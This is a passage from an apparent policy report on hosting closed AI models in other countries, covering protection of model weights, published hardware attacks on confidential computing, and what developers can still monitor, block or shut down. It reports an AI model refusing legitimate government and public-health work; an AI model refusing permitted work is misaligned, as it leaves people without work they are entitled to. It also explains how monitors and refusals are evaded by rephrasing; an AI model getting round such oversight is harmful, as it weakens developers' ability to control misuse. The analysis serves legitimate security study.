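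The UAE is now reconsidering the design. Four of six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the single campus of ten square miles would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering underground sites, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. They were also discussing drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power. The first phase would continue in place with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

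Protection will raise the cost, though nobody has published a figure for the redesign. Fattah and colleagues cite an estimate that perimeter walls, server shielding and similar measures add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells such protection, and excludes tunnels in mountains and air defences.

The strikes show that data residency can conflict with continuity of service. A cloud company normally moves customers' work to another region if it loses a site, but that would break a residency commitment. OpenAI also keeps backups of customer content in the selected region. A customer with strict residency rules in a small country under attack might have to choose between an outage and sending its data abroad, and it would be wise to decide in advance who may make that choice. Spreading the data centres around the UAE would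 help against a single strike but would help less against a long campaign.

American branding also puts a data centre at greater risk. Iran chose these targets for their connection to the United States, and a data centre run by a local company might have attracted less attention. But partners with a stake in the country may help to defend it. Fattah and colleagues report that the project is said to have dropped the Stargate name for its first phase. The war may not be the reason, because OpenAI has also stopped using the name for newer projects elsewhere.

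### The agreements of November 2026

The partnership grew despite this. On 2 November, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI signed four agreements with local organisations, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, with inference inside the UAE. The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals* adds that AI agents will continuously forecast the supply, demand and price of crude oil for ADNOC. Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to bring the models to government, companies and education.

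The fourth agreement is the closest to ordinary government work. Abu Dhabi will convert selected policies and regulations into a form software can process, so that an AI system can check applications for permits and certificates against them. The system must cite the rule behind each assessment, and officials still make the decision. A food-import pilot with the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority is already running and uses OpenAI's inference residency in the UAE.

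This is the clearest example so far of a government using an American frontier model on local machines for its own work, though at a modest scale and with only one authority in the pilot. Abu Dhabi could also keep using the machine-readable regulations if it left OpenAI, since they should work with another developer's model. ADNOC would find it harder to leave if its forecasts and purchasing decisions came to depend on agents built around one company's models.

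Developers can also depend on customer countries for money. In October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was in talks with Emirati funds, including the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, about anchoring a $30 billion financing round. State-backed funds in the region also hold significant stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX, according to Fattah and colleagues. OpenAI would have good reason to avoid cutting off a country that had just financed it. Few other governments can buy that kind of assurance, and OpenAI would still have to obey a US government order to cut the country off.

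### The United Kingdom and Norway

OpenAI was to be a tenant in both the UK and Norway. It announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale. OpenAI would explore taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, so that its models could run in Britain for uses where jurisdiction matters. Under Stargate Norway, announced two months earlier, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker would build a site near Narvik with a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, and OpenAI would be its first big customer.

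By the time Meinhardt and colleagues published their survey in July 2026, OpenAI had shelved the British project on its own initiative, a decision they call a sharp blow to Britain's hopes for sovereign AI. They also list Norway and some large sites in the United States among the flagship projects from which OpenAI had begun to distance itself. They tentatively suggest that OpenAI may be moving away from building infrastructure, or may want to show investors some financial discipline before it sells shares to the public.

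Both explanations concern OpenAI's own business, and the British project stopped without any quarrel between London and Washington. Debates about sovereign AI tend to focus instead on hostile orders from a foreign government, with good reason after Anthropic had to disable two models in June 2026. The wording of the British announcement allowed OpenAI to stop, since a company that promises to explore renting chips can decide against it with little consequence. A government that relies on such a project for its own services would need a binding commitment to a minimum capacity for a fixed period, with a penalty for leaving early.

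The two countries lost less than they might have, because OpenAI left before public services relied on local inference. The loss is also smaller because, in such arrangements, others own the building, the power connection and the chips, and can look for a new tenant. British customers can still use OpenAI's models over the internet and store their data in the United Kingdom, one of OpenAI's data-residency regions, but they cannot keep inference there under the standard service.

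### Germany

In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, which would bring OpenAI's models to public employees in 2026. The models would run on SAP's Delos Cloud rather than on a gigawatt campus. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI. Even allowing for chips newer and faster than the H100, that is a tiny fraction of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, and a more plausible size for one country's civil service.

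On paper, this would give a German ministry more control than inference residency does, because a German company would administer the machines. The service would still depend on OpenAI for the model, Microsoft for the cloud software and probably Nvidia for the chips. Any one of these American companies could delay a new version.

With 2026 nearly over, it remains unconfirmed whether the service has opened. Meanwhile, Deutsche Telekom and SAP won the contract for the federal government's shared AI platform in May 2026. KIPITZ, the assistant planned for that platform, overlaps with the most obvious uses for OpenAI's models in a ministry. SAP is a partner in both projects. The ministries may end up with both, perhaps using the domestic platform for routine work and OpenAI's models for harder tasks, but OpenAI's service has yet to prove itself in use.

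### National programmes from other companies

Nvidia's programme reaches more countries than OpenAI's and makes the opposite offer. It sells "AI factories", complete, pre-designed computing centres that it can in some cases install within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported the creation of AI factories in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. The local partner is usually a telecoms company that puts the chips in its existing data centres. In Ecuador, the operator Telconet uses its AI factory for urban safety, among other things.

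In these projects, the host country's company owns and operates the machines, and Nvidia supplies tools and its own open-weight models, the Nemotron family, for building local ones. This gives the country more control over the hardware and the model than any of OpenAI's partnerships, which provide access to a frontier model but little control over it. However, the models are weaker than the strongest closed ones, which only their developers can provide. The country also remains tied to Nvidia, since moving to another company's chips would mean rewriting much of its software.

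Saudi Arabia is trying to attract several companies at once. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than six gigawatts of data centres and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion to build them, according to Fattah and colleagues. Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts in the country's first AI zone by 2028, and Microsoft planned to open its Saudi cloud region to customers in November 2026. These are commitments to capacity, and a local cloud region does not by itself place a closed frontier model in the country. xAI, now SpaceXAI, went further in November 2025 by announcing a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain and a nationwide deployment of its Grok models. If that goes ahead as announced, Saudi Arabia would host the weights of a closed American model on a scale comparable to Abu Dhabi's first phase.

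Some of Anthropic's partnerships with governments do not place model weights in the country. Its agreement with Iceland, also of November 2025, gave teachers around the country access to Claude as an online service. A government that wanted to run Claude in the country's own buildings would have to turn to Amazon's December 2026 offer, and Google likewise provides Gemini for local sites through its cloud business. In those cases the government signs a contract for a product with published features. Such a contract is less impressive at a summit than a promise of a gigawatt of computing capacity, but the ministry can ask to see the product working before it pays.

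## How are the weights protected in the host country, and how well?

When Google runs Gemini on an isolated site or Amazon installs Claude in a customer's data centre, a copy of a closed model sits in a building that its developer does not control. The developer has to keep that copy secret from hackers and burglars, and also from the people who run the building, who may work for the customer. The main technical protection is confidential computing. It does not stop every attacker, so a careful supplier adds guards, staff checks and tamper detection.

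### How a protected model starts

Suppose the health ministry runs its summarising model on a server with an Intel processor and eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a server of this kind. With confidential computing switched on, the model starts like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its own systems. They travel over a network or on a drive, and the ministry can store the file but cannot read it.
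2. The Intel processor sets up a protected virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside the computer. The hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the server's administrators never hold. The GPUs start in a matching protected mode.
3. As the software loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it. The chips then sign the attestation with secret keys that Intel and Nvidia built into them.
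4. A key server, which holds the decryption key for the weights, checks that the signatures lead back to the two manufacturers and that the fingerprints match software the developer approved. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only the protected machine can open.
5. The protected machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection. The GPUs also encrypt what they send to one another.
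6. When the power goes off, the memory loses its contents, and the server has to go through the check again.

*Amulet* (2025), a paper on protecting models that run on users' own devices, describes the same order, with the key arriving only after attestation. The order matters because the encrypted file is useless without the key, so the secret to guard is a key of typically 32 bytes rather than a terabyte of weights.

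The weights are still exposed in one place, the GPU's own memory. According to *CloakLM*, they are unencrypted there, and access rules keep unauthorised programs away from them. Encrypting them would slow the GPU down too much, because it rereads the weights for every fragment of a word it produces. That memory is in the same package as the chip, so tapping it is much harder than tapping the main memory, whose modules a technician can unplug.

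Elsewhere the protection slows models only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off, and found that it slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 per cent. The GPUs calculate as fast as before, but every command the processor sends them takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of an answer, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands together, each step took only 4 per cent longer. Poorly configured software can lose 30 to 40 per cent of its speed, so a ministry that finds its protected model slow should check the software's configuration before it switches the protection off. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on speed.

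The same technology also helps protect the ministry's data. Nvidia says that when Gemini runs on its Blackwell chips in this mode, customers' prompts and the data they use to adapt the model stay encrypted. The ministry's software can check the attestation before it sends a patient record.

### Where the key sits

In a connected deployment, the developer or its cloud partner can keep the key server in its own country. The ministry's machine then needs to fetch the key every time it starts, so the supplier has a record of each start and can refuse it. The supplier can also withhold the key from a server with outdated firmware, the low-level software built into the chips, until the operator updates it. Someone who unplugs and steals the server cannot read the encrypted weights on it without the key.

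An isolated site cannot get the key that decrypts a model's weights from a server abroad, so someone has to bring the key into the country, along with a machine that controls its release. Such keys are usually kept in a hardware security module, a small sealed computer that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Google's datasheet for its air-gapped racks shows one on site. A model's key would naturally be kept in a module like this, although Google may handle Gemini's key differently.

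Isolation weakens the protection in several ways. The encrypted weights and the key are in the same building, so an attacker no longer has to break into a system in another country. The developer cannot see failed attempts to get the key or refuse a request for it. The on-site checker also needs an up-to-date list of chips and firmware with known flaws, which someone has to deliver by hand. If the secret inside a chip leaks, the checker will keep accepting that chip until the next delivery.

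Someone also has to administer the module. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that designers need to settle early who generates, holds and replaces the keys. In today's confidential computing, they write, the hardware vendor does this by default. In an isolated deployment, the developer, the cloud company and the host country's operator each have a claim to the job. If the developer lets the ministry's contractor administer the module, it is trusting that contractor with the model.

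Where the keys are stored affects how easily a customer can restart a model after a power cut, as with the single-server version of Gemini that Cirrascale sells. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, explained in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that the model exists only in volatile memory, which goes blank without power. To load a new version, the server connects briefly to Google over a private line. For customers who cannot allow even that, Cirrascale wipes the old server, takes it away and delivers another with the new model on it. Driggers did not explain how a server that never connects gets its model back after a power cut. It would need either another delivery or an encrypted copy and a key on the site, which is more convenient for the customer but riskier for Google. This would matter to a ministry in the Gulf, where drone strikes have cut the power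 to data centres.

### Rooms, staff and tamper switches

The cryptography depends on physical conditions that somebody has to maintain. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the strictest conditions would be. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it adapts the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

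In this design, the rooms have no windows, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out of the equipment. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. They may not bring in phones or other wireless devices. Only staff in the top tier of a five-tier vetting system may be there unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must approve any operation on the weights. The chips should detect tampering and, where appropriate, erase their data.

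The draft is meant mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, and a model that summarises patient records may not need all the draft's measures. But those measures take years to plan, starting with the building, so a ministry that hopes to host the strongest models late in the decade would have to start on the rooms soon.

Some products already include a simple form of tamper response. Driggers said that if anyone interferes with the protection on Cirrascale's Gemini server, the machine records the violation and switches itself off, which erases the model. It then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again. A clumsy technician or a false alarm could therefore stop the ministry's service until a replacement arrives, so it would be sensible to pay for a spare.

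Insiders are harder to guard against than burglars because their jobs give them access. Gekker and colleagues point out that a single compromised insider could take years of research in minutes. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. Ordinary commercial background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues want AI companies to also check debts, foreign contacts and foreign travel, as government clearances do, and to repeat the checks over time.

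That advice is difficult to follow in another country. An American company cannot easily look into the finances or contacts of a technician in Kuala Lumpur, and the host government may not want it to. Thiergart and colleagues list how to screen staff who are not US citizens, and staff in offices abroad, as unanswered questions.

In a short statement, *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, OpenAI promises layered protection in partner countries, including hardware-backed security and measures against insiders. It says this protection will increase as its models become more capable. It also promises to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and to let nobody have access without its direct approval. OpenAI says it will review the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models may be unsuitable for some places.

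The promise about staff gives OpenAI a veto over who may log in or join the team, but it cannot bind police who arrive with a warrant. The promise about reviews may matter more in practice, since it lets OpenAI withhold a model from a site whose security it considers too weak. This may partly explain why the UAE's local service started with a single model, though a shortage of local chips would explain that just as well. The statement includes no test that a site must pass, so a partner country cannot know in advance what it must build to qualify for the next model.

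### How fast could the weights leave?

Suppose the ministry's model takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and an attacker can read the decrypted weights inside the server. Sending them out over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second would take a little over 13 minutes. If hardware limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, it would take about 93 days.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, built into the hardware, because they hold even if nobody has noticed the attack. The limits work because weights are much larger than answers. At 3,000 bytes per summary, the limited line still carries about 40 summaries a second, or more than three million a day.

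Still, most installations last longer than 93 days. The limit gives the guards time to notice a leak, but if nobody is looking for one, the weights will eventually get out. An attacker who first compressed them to half their size, losing some quality, would need only 46 days. If the ministry cut the limit to 100 kilobits a second, a full copy would take about two and a half years, and the line could still carry four summaries a second. A model that produced images or long reports would need a higher limit.

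The limiter's location also matters. On an isolated site, the attacker may be in the same building, so the limit has to apply to the cable between the server and the ministry's own network. The limiter doesn't protect the developer if the ministry's staff can replace it unnoticed.

A limit on network speed also does nothing against someone who removes the hardware. A person who walks out with the drives can take the whole terabyte in minutes, but the file is encrypted, so its value depends on the key. The limit doesn't protect the key either, because at 1 megabit a second, a 32-byte key can be sent in less than a thousandth of a second.

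### Which attackers does this stop?

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines five security levels, each designed to withstand a stronger attacker than the one below. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains levels 1, 3 and 5 in much the same terms as the table. The examples in the table's last column apply the levels to the ministry.

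| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example at the ministry's site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A bored employee who guesses passwords |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | A gang that scans government networks for known flaws |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An administrator who takes a bribe from a rival company |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | A foreign intelligence service for which the ministry is one target among many |
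| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest state agencies | A foreign intelligence service that wants these weights above almost anything else |

If the firmware is current, the room is locked and staff follow the rules, confidential computing should defeat the attackers in the first two rows and most of the syndicates in the third. These attackers would usually come in over a network, and they would find the weights encrypted even if they took over the server. The bribed administrator is a harder case because he can also open the server cabinet. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have published an independent rating of a site like this.

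Confidence drops quickly above that. Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, who ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security. The paper says that current versions were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Even the best installations depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Employees of Irregular, which sells security testing and would gain from more demand for it, co-wrote the paper, but specialists outside the company make the same criticism.

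Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at the top security level, SL5, as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. Their task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They also identify gaps in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on the Intel or AMD processor next to the GPU to isolate memory and check code. An attacker who defeats that processor has therefore gone a long way towards defeating Nvidia's protection. They warn that someone could smuggle data out by combining operations that are each permitted, which no check on the individual programs would catch.

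Outsiders cannot easily look for other gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study listed by IBM Research, describes Nvidia's GPU protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, and the researchers had to reconstruct how the system fits together. Gekker and colleagues note that companies can hire expensive teams to test their security by imitating criminals and some state agencies, but that no commercial team can fully imitate a well-resourced state.

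RAND extended its framework in July 2026 to cover algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An in-country deployment exposes some of this knowledge because the staff who keep the model running learn how the developer serves it efficiently, and encryption does not protect what they remember.

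### Attacks on confidential computing

Since October 2025, several research teams have shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes two attacks from that autumn, one by Georgia Tech and Purdue and the other by KU Leuven and Birmingham. The teams broke both the secrecy of the protected memory and the attestation with equipment costing 50 to 1,000 dollars. They did not need a software bug or a specialized laboratory.

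Those attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. A few weeks later, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which works on current memory. According to CyberInsider, the equipment cost under 1,000 dollars, partly because the team bought second-hand parts. The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines that the checking systems still trusted.

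A stolen attestation key is worse for a model developer than an attacker reading some of a machine's memory, because whoever has the key can sign a false statement that a machine is protected. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can also use such keys against Nvidia's GPU protection and run AI workloads unprotected on a machine that appears protected. A key server working as designed would accept the false statement and release the key for the weights, giving the attacker a usable copy of the model.

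*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) reports a still cheaper attack. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the device costs under 200 dollars, and the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. The researchers say the device is smaller than earlier equipment and takes minutes to install. On Intel's protection for virtual machines, they gained full control of the protected machine and could forge attestation. The effect on AMD's version was more limited. The flaw is in the hardware, so no simple software update will fix it.

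Intel and AMD responded to each attack in much the same way, accepting the findings but saying that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models, the lists of dangers a product is meant to withstand. SecurityWeek reports this for TEE.fail and the two earlier attacks, and SC Media reports it for DDRop. The position makes sense for an ordinary cloud, where a large company guards the building and the customer mainly fears a curious administrator or another customer's software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that chip designers gave up resistance to physical attack in exchange for very low overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent.

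When a developer runs its model inside a customer country, it is worried about the people who control the building. Chip makers have told customers that their chips do not protect against those people, so a developer that sends weights abroad has to rely on locks, guards and trust instead.

The chip makers do take responsibility for attacks that work through software alone. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes one that let a server's administrator run code inside a protected virtual machine. A German team at the CISPA research centre disclosed it in January 2026. AMD rated it as medium severity and had already issued fixes for most of the affected chips. In April researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed another, called Fabricked, which worked every time they tried it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric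 to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it let a cloud operator read and change the protected memory and forge attestation without physical access. AMD published updates for this one too.

A connected server can get a security update within days, and the supplier can withhold the key until the server installs it. On an isolated site, the operator has to carry the update in, and the on-site checker has to be set to reject the old version. Until then, the site's own administrators are the people best placed to exploit the unpatched flaw.

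Attestation shows that a machine is running genuine software but not which machine it is or where it is. An attacker can therefore let a user check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none of them prevented this. Patient records could go to a machine the ministry never approved, and a key server that relied on the same kind of connection might send its key to the wrong place. The developer also cannot tell from attestation alone whether its server is still in the country to which it was delivered.

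All of these were demonstrations by researchers, who warn the manufacturers before publishing their results. The demonstrations show that the cost of the equipment no longer protects anyone. An attacker still needs access to the machine and specialist skill, and still risks getting caught.

### If the host state is the attacker

A government that wanted the weights could remove all three obstacles. It controls the police and often the guards, it can call on its own specialists, and nobody in the country can arrest its agents. RAND's levels rate how well an organisation defends its own sites, and most of the physical measures at the higher levels depend on the guards being loyal to the developer.

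If soldiers take over the data centre during a diplomatic crisis and the power goes off, the weights disappear from memory. In a connected deployment, the supplier then stops releasing keys, so the soldiers have only the encrypted file. If they keep the machines running, the model goes on answering questions because the server already has its key. The supplier could stop this by making each approval expire after, say, a day. But a broken cable would then also stop the ministry's work after a day, so the ministry has good reason to ask for a longer period.

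The state's engineers could also attack the running machines for as long as they liked. On an isolated site, they would have physical access to the hardware security module too. These modules can erase their keys when someone tampers with them, but Gekker and colleagues note that the main American standard for them was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind. Leading firms estimate that protection against such attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. Gekker and colleagues propose a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them, with no general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. They think it is probably several years from production.

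If the state seized the weights openly, the developer would know, and the state would lose updates, support and probably its supply of American chips in return for a model that will be out of date within a year or so. The state would lose much less by stealing the weights secretly. A technician alone with the server during a maintenance visit could give the state a copy, and the ministry would go on paying its invoices and receiving new versions, which the state could copy too. The developer's best protections against secret theft are the ones that leave evidence: seals on the cabinets, cameras whose recordings leave the country, and inspections by its own staff at times the host does not choose. Cameras are harder to use at an isolated site, so inspections matter more there.

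Requiring two people to be present protects less well against a state than against a thief. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to be corrupt at the same time, but a government can threaten both under the same law, or threaten their families. Background checks look for ties to foreign powers, so they miss a local technician's ties to the host state. Employees may also cooperate out of patriotism and see nothing wrong in it.

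The developer can reduce this risk by never giving local staff a whole key. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a secret cryptographically so that no one person can use it alone. If a required share stays in another country, the host state cannot get the whole key by pressuring people within its borders. This suits a connected deployment, but on an isolated site someone would have to bring the missing share after every restart, a delay few hospitals could accept during a working day.

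How hard a state would try to steal the weights depends on what else it can get. It can already download Kimi K3, so theft is worth the trouble only for a model that is clearly better than the open ones. It can also train its own model on the answers of the one it hosts (distillation). Gekker and colleagues regard distillation as an unsolved problem even for their proposed sealed device, because the device is useless unless answers can leave it. The developer can limit its losses by sending a model one generation behind its best. It could make that choice in a review before each deployment, such as the one OpenAI promises. The ministry would then be paying for a model only a little better than one it could have downloaded.

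## What can the developer still see, change or switch off?

A host country can break a developer's rules without stealing the model's weights. For example, an interior ministry could use a well-guarded copy of the model to track journalists. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can respond by monitoring use, blocking harmful requests, closing accounts, replacing the model with an improved version or shutting down the service. A developer can't do any of these fully without access to the running system, which it may not have when the model runs in the host country.

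| Function | Connected deployment | Isolated deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Possible, if the contract and the hardware let the supplier read prompts or reports about them | Logs stay on the site |
| Blocking requests | The model's training, plus filters that the supplier can update | The model's training, plus any filter delivered with it |
| Closing accounts | The supplier can cut off the whole customer; the customer usually manages its own users | The operator decides |
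| Updating the model | The supplier sends a new version over the network | Staff carry it in, and the operator can decline it |
| Shutting down | The supplier stops the service or withholds the key | The supplier can refuse to send new versions |

A network link does not guarantee all five. If Amazon's isolation hardware works as the company describes, Amazon and Anthropic can update or stop Claude in a customer's data centre but cannot read a suspicious prompt.

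### Evidence from American classified networks

The best public evidence on what a developer can still do after it hands over a model comes from the United States' own classified networks. American military and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used other companies' platforms to access Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work.

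In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to label the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defence work. Anthropic sued in two federal courts. Much of the argument was about what the company could do to a model the Pentagon was already running.

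The Pentagon case is only an analogy for a foreign host. The customer was the developer's own government, which had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. It could threaten to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. A Malaysian or German ministry has no such power over an American company, and a developer might insist on more control over a foreign site than over the Pentagon. The technical facts carry over better than the legal ones, since a model that its developer cannot reach works the same way whoever owns the machine.

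### Seeing use and blocking requests

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three layers. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so the model refuses some requests. It runs safeguards alongside the model that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. It also has a usage policy that customers agree to follow.

Claude Gov has much weaker protection. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them, and the monitor cannot block anything or change what the model does. The usage policy is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If an officer had used Claude Gov to build files on American citizens, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

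The developer's remaining control is training, because a model refuses the same kinds of request wherever it runs. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Gov to handle classified material, which the ordinary version may refuse to work with. Trained refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to let the agency do its job. A health ministry that asked an isolated model about a dangerous virus might meet the same refusals and have to wait for someone to bring a new version on a drive.

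Refusals also offer less protection on an isolated site. A user whose request is refused can keep rephrasing it, and nobody at the developer sees the attempts. On its own service, the developer could notice the pattern and close the account.

### Closing accounts

Closing accounts is a strong measure when the developer controls access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that it shut down party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude.

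The developer's customer is usually the ministry or a local cloud company, and that customer decides which employees get a login. A developer with a network link could cut off the whole ministry over one abusive official, but hospital doctors would lose their summaries too, so the threat is hard to use for anything short of a serious breach. At an isolated site, the developer has to ask the operator to remove the official and take its word that it did.

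### Updating the model and shutting it down

In March 2026 Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court that the company could not remotely disable Claude or change its behaviour once the Pentagon was running it, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). The news site AIChief reports that he was describing an air-gapped system managed by a third-party contractor.

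Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the appeals court in Washington, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch". Its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model, and they cannot operate or read any monitoring program there. Anthropic engineers with security clearance get access only if the Pentagon admits them, and they work under its supervision. The company can therefore influence the model only before the Pentagon starts using it.

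Anthropic made these statements while defending itself, so it had good reason to understate its control. But the government did not rebut them in the California case, and the judge treated them as undisputed.

The model on such a system does not change after delivery. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software; it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it for real work, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. A ministry with the same arrangement could refuse an upgrade it disliked, but it could also keep using a version with a serious flaw after the developer had fixed the flaw everywhere else.

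A developer has much more power to switch off a connected service than a model at an isolated site. In the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models within days of releasing them (Uren, 2026, *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*). An expiring key would give the developer some of this power at an isolated site.

### The Pentagon's fear of a veto

The Pentagon set out its case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. He argued that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that it was seeking an "operational veto" by restricting use beyond what the law requires. He later gave two examples. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. In a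 conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic took no action to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February order that the company had no objection to it.

The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

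On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and the contract allowed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case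 Next?*, 2026).

The rulings conflict less on the technology than their results suggest. The California judge looked mainly for a way to interfere with a model after delivery and found none. The Washington majority was concerned with what Anthropic could build in before delivery. A developer that cannot switch off a delivered model can still decide, months beforehand, which tasks it will refuse. Isolation does not remove that power, although the customer can find many of the refusals by testing the model before relying on it.

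The Pentagon's complaint would be more natural from a foreign state. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* whether a government is truly sovereign if a private firm can restrict its use of a decisive military technology. He adds that smaller powers are still struggling to make commercial AI products available within their borders. They are in a poor position to demand a model without limits. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and on 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks.

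### OpenAI's different design

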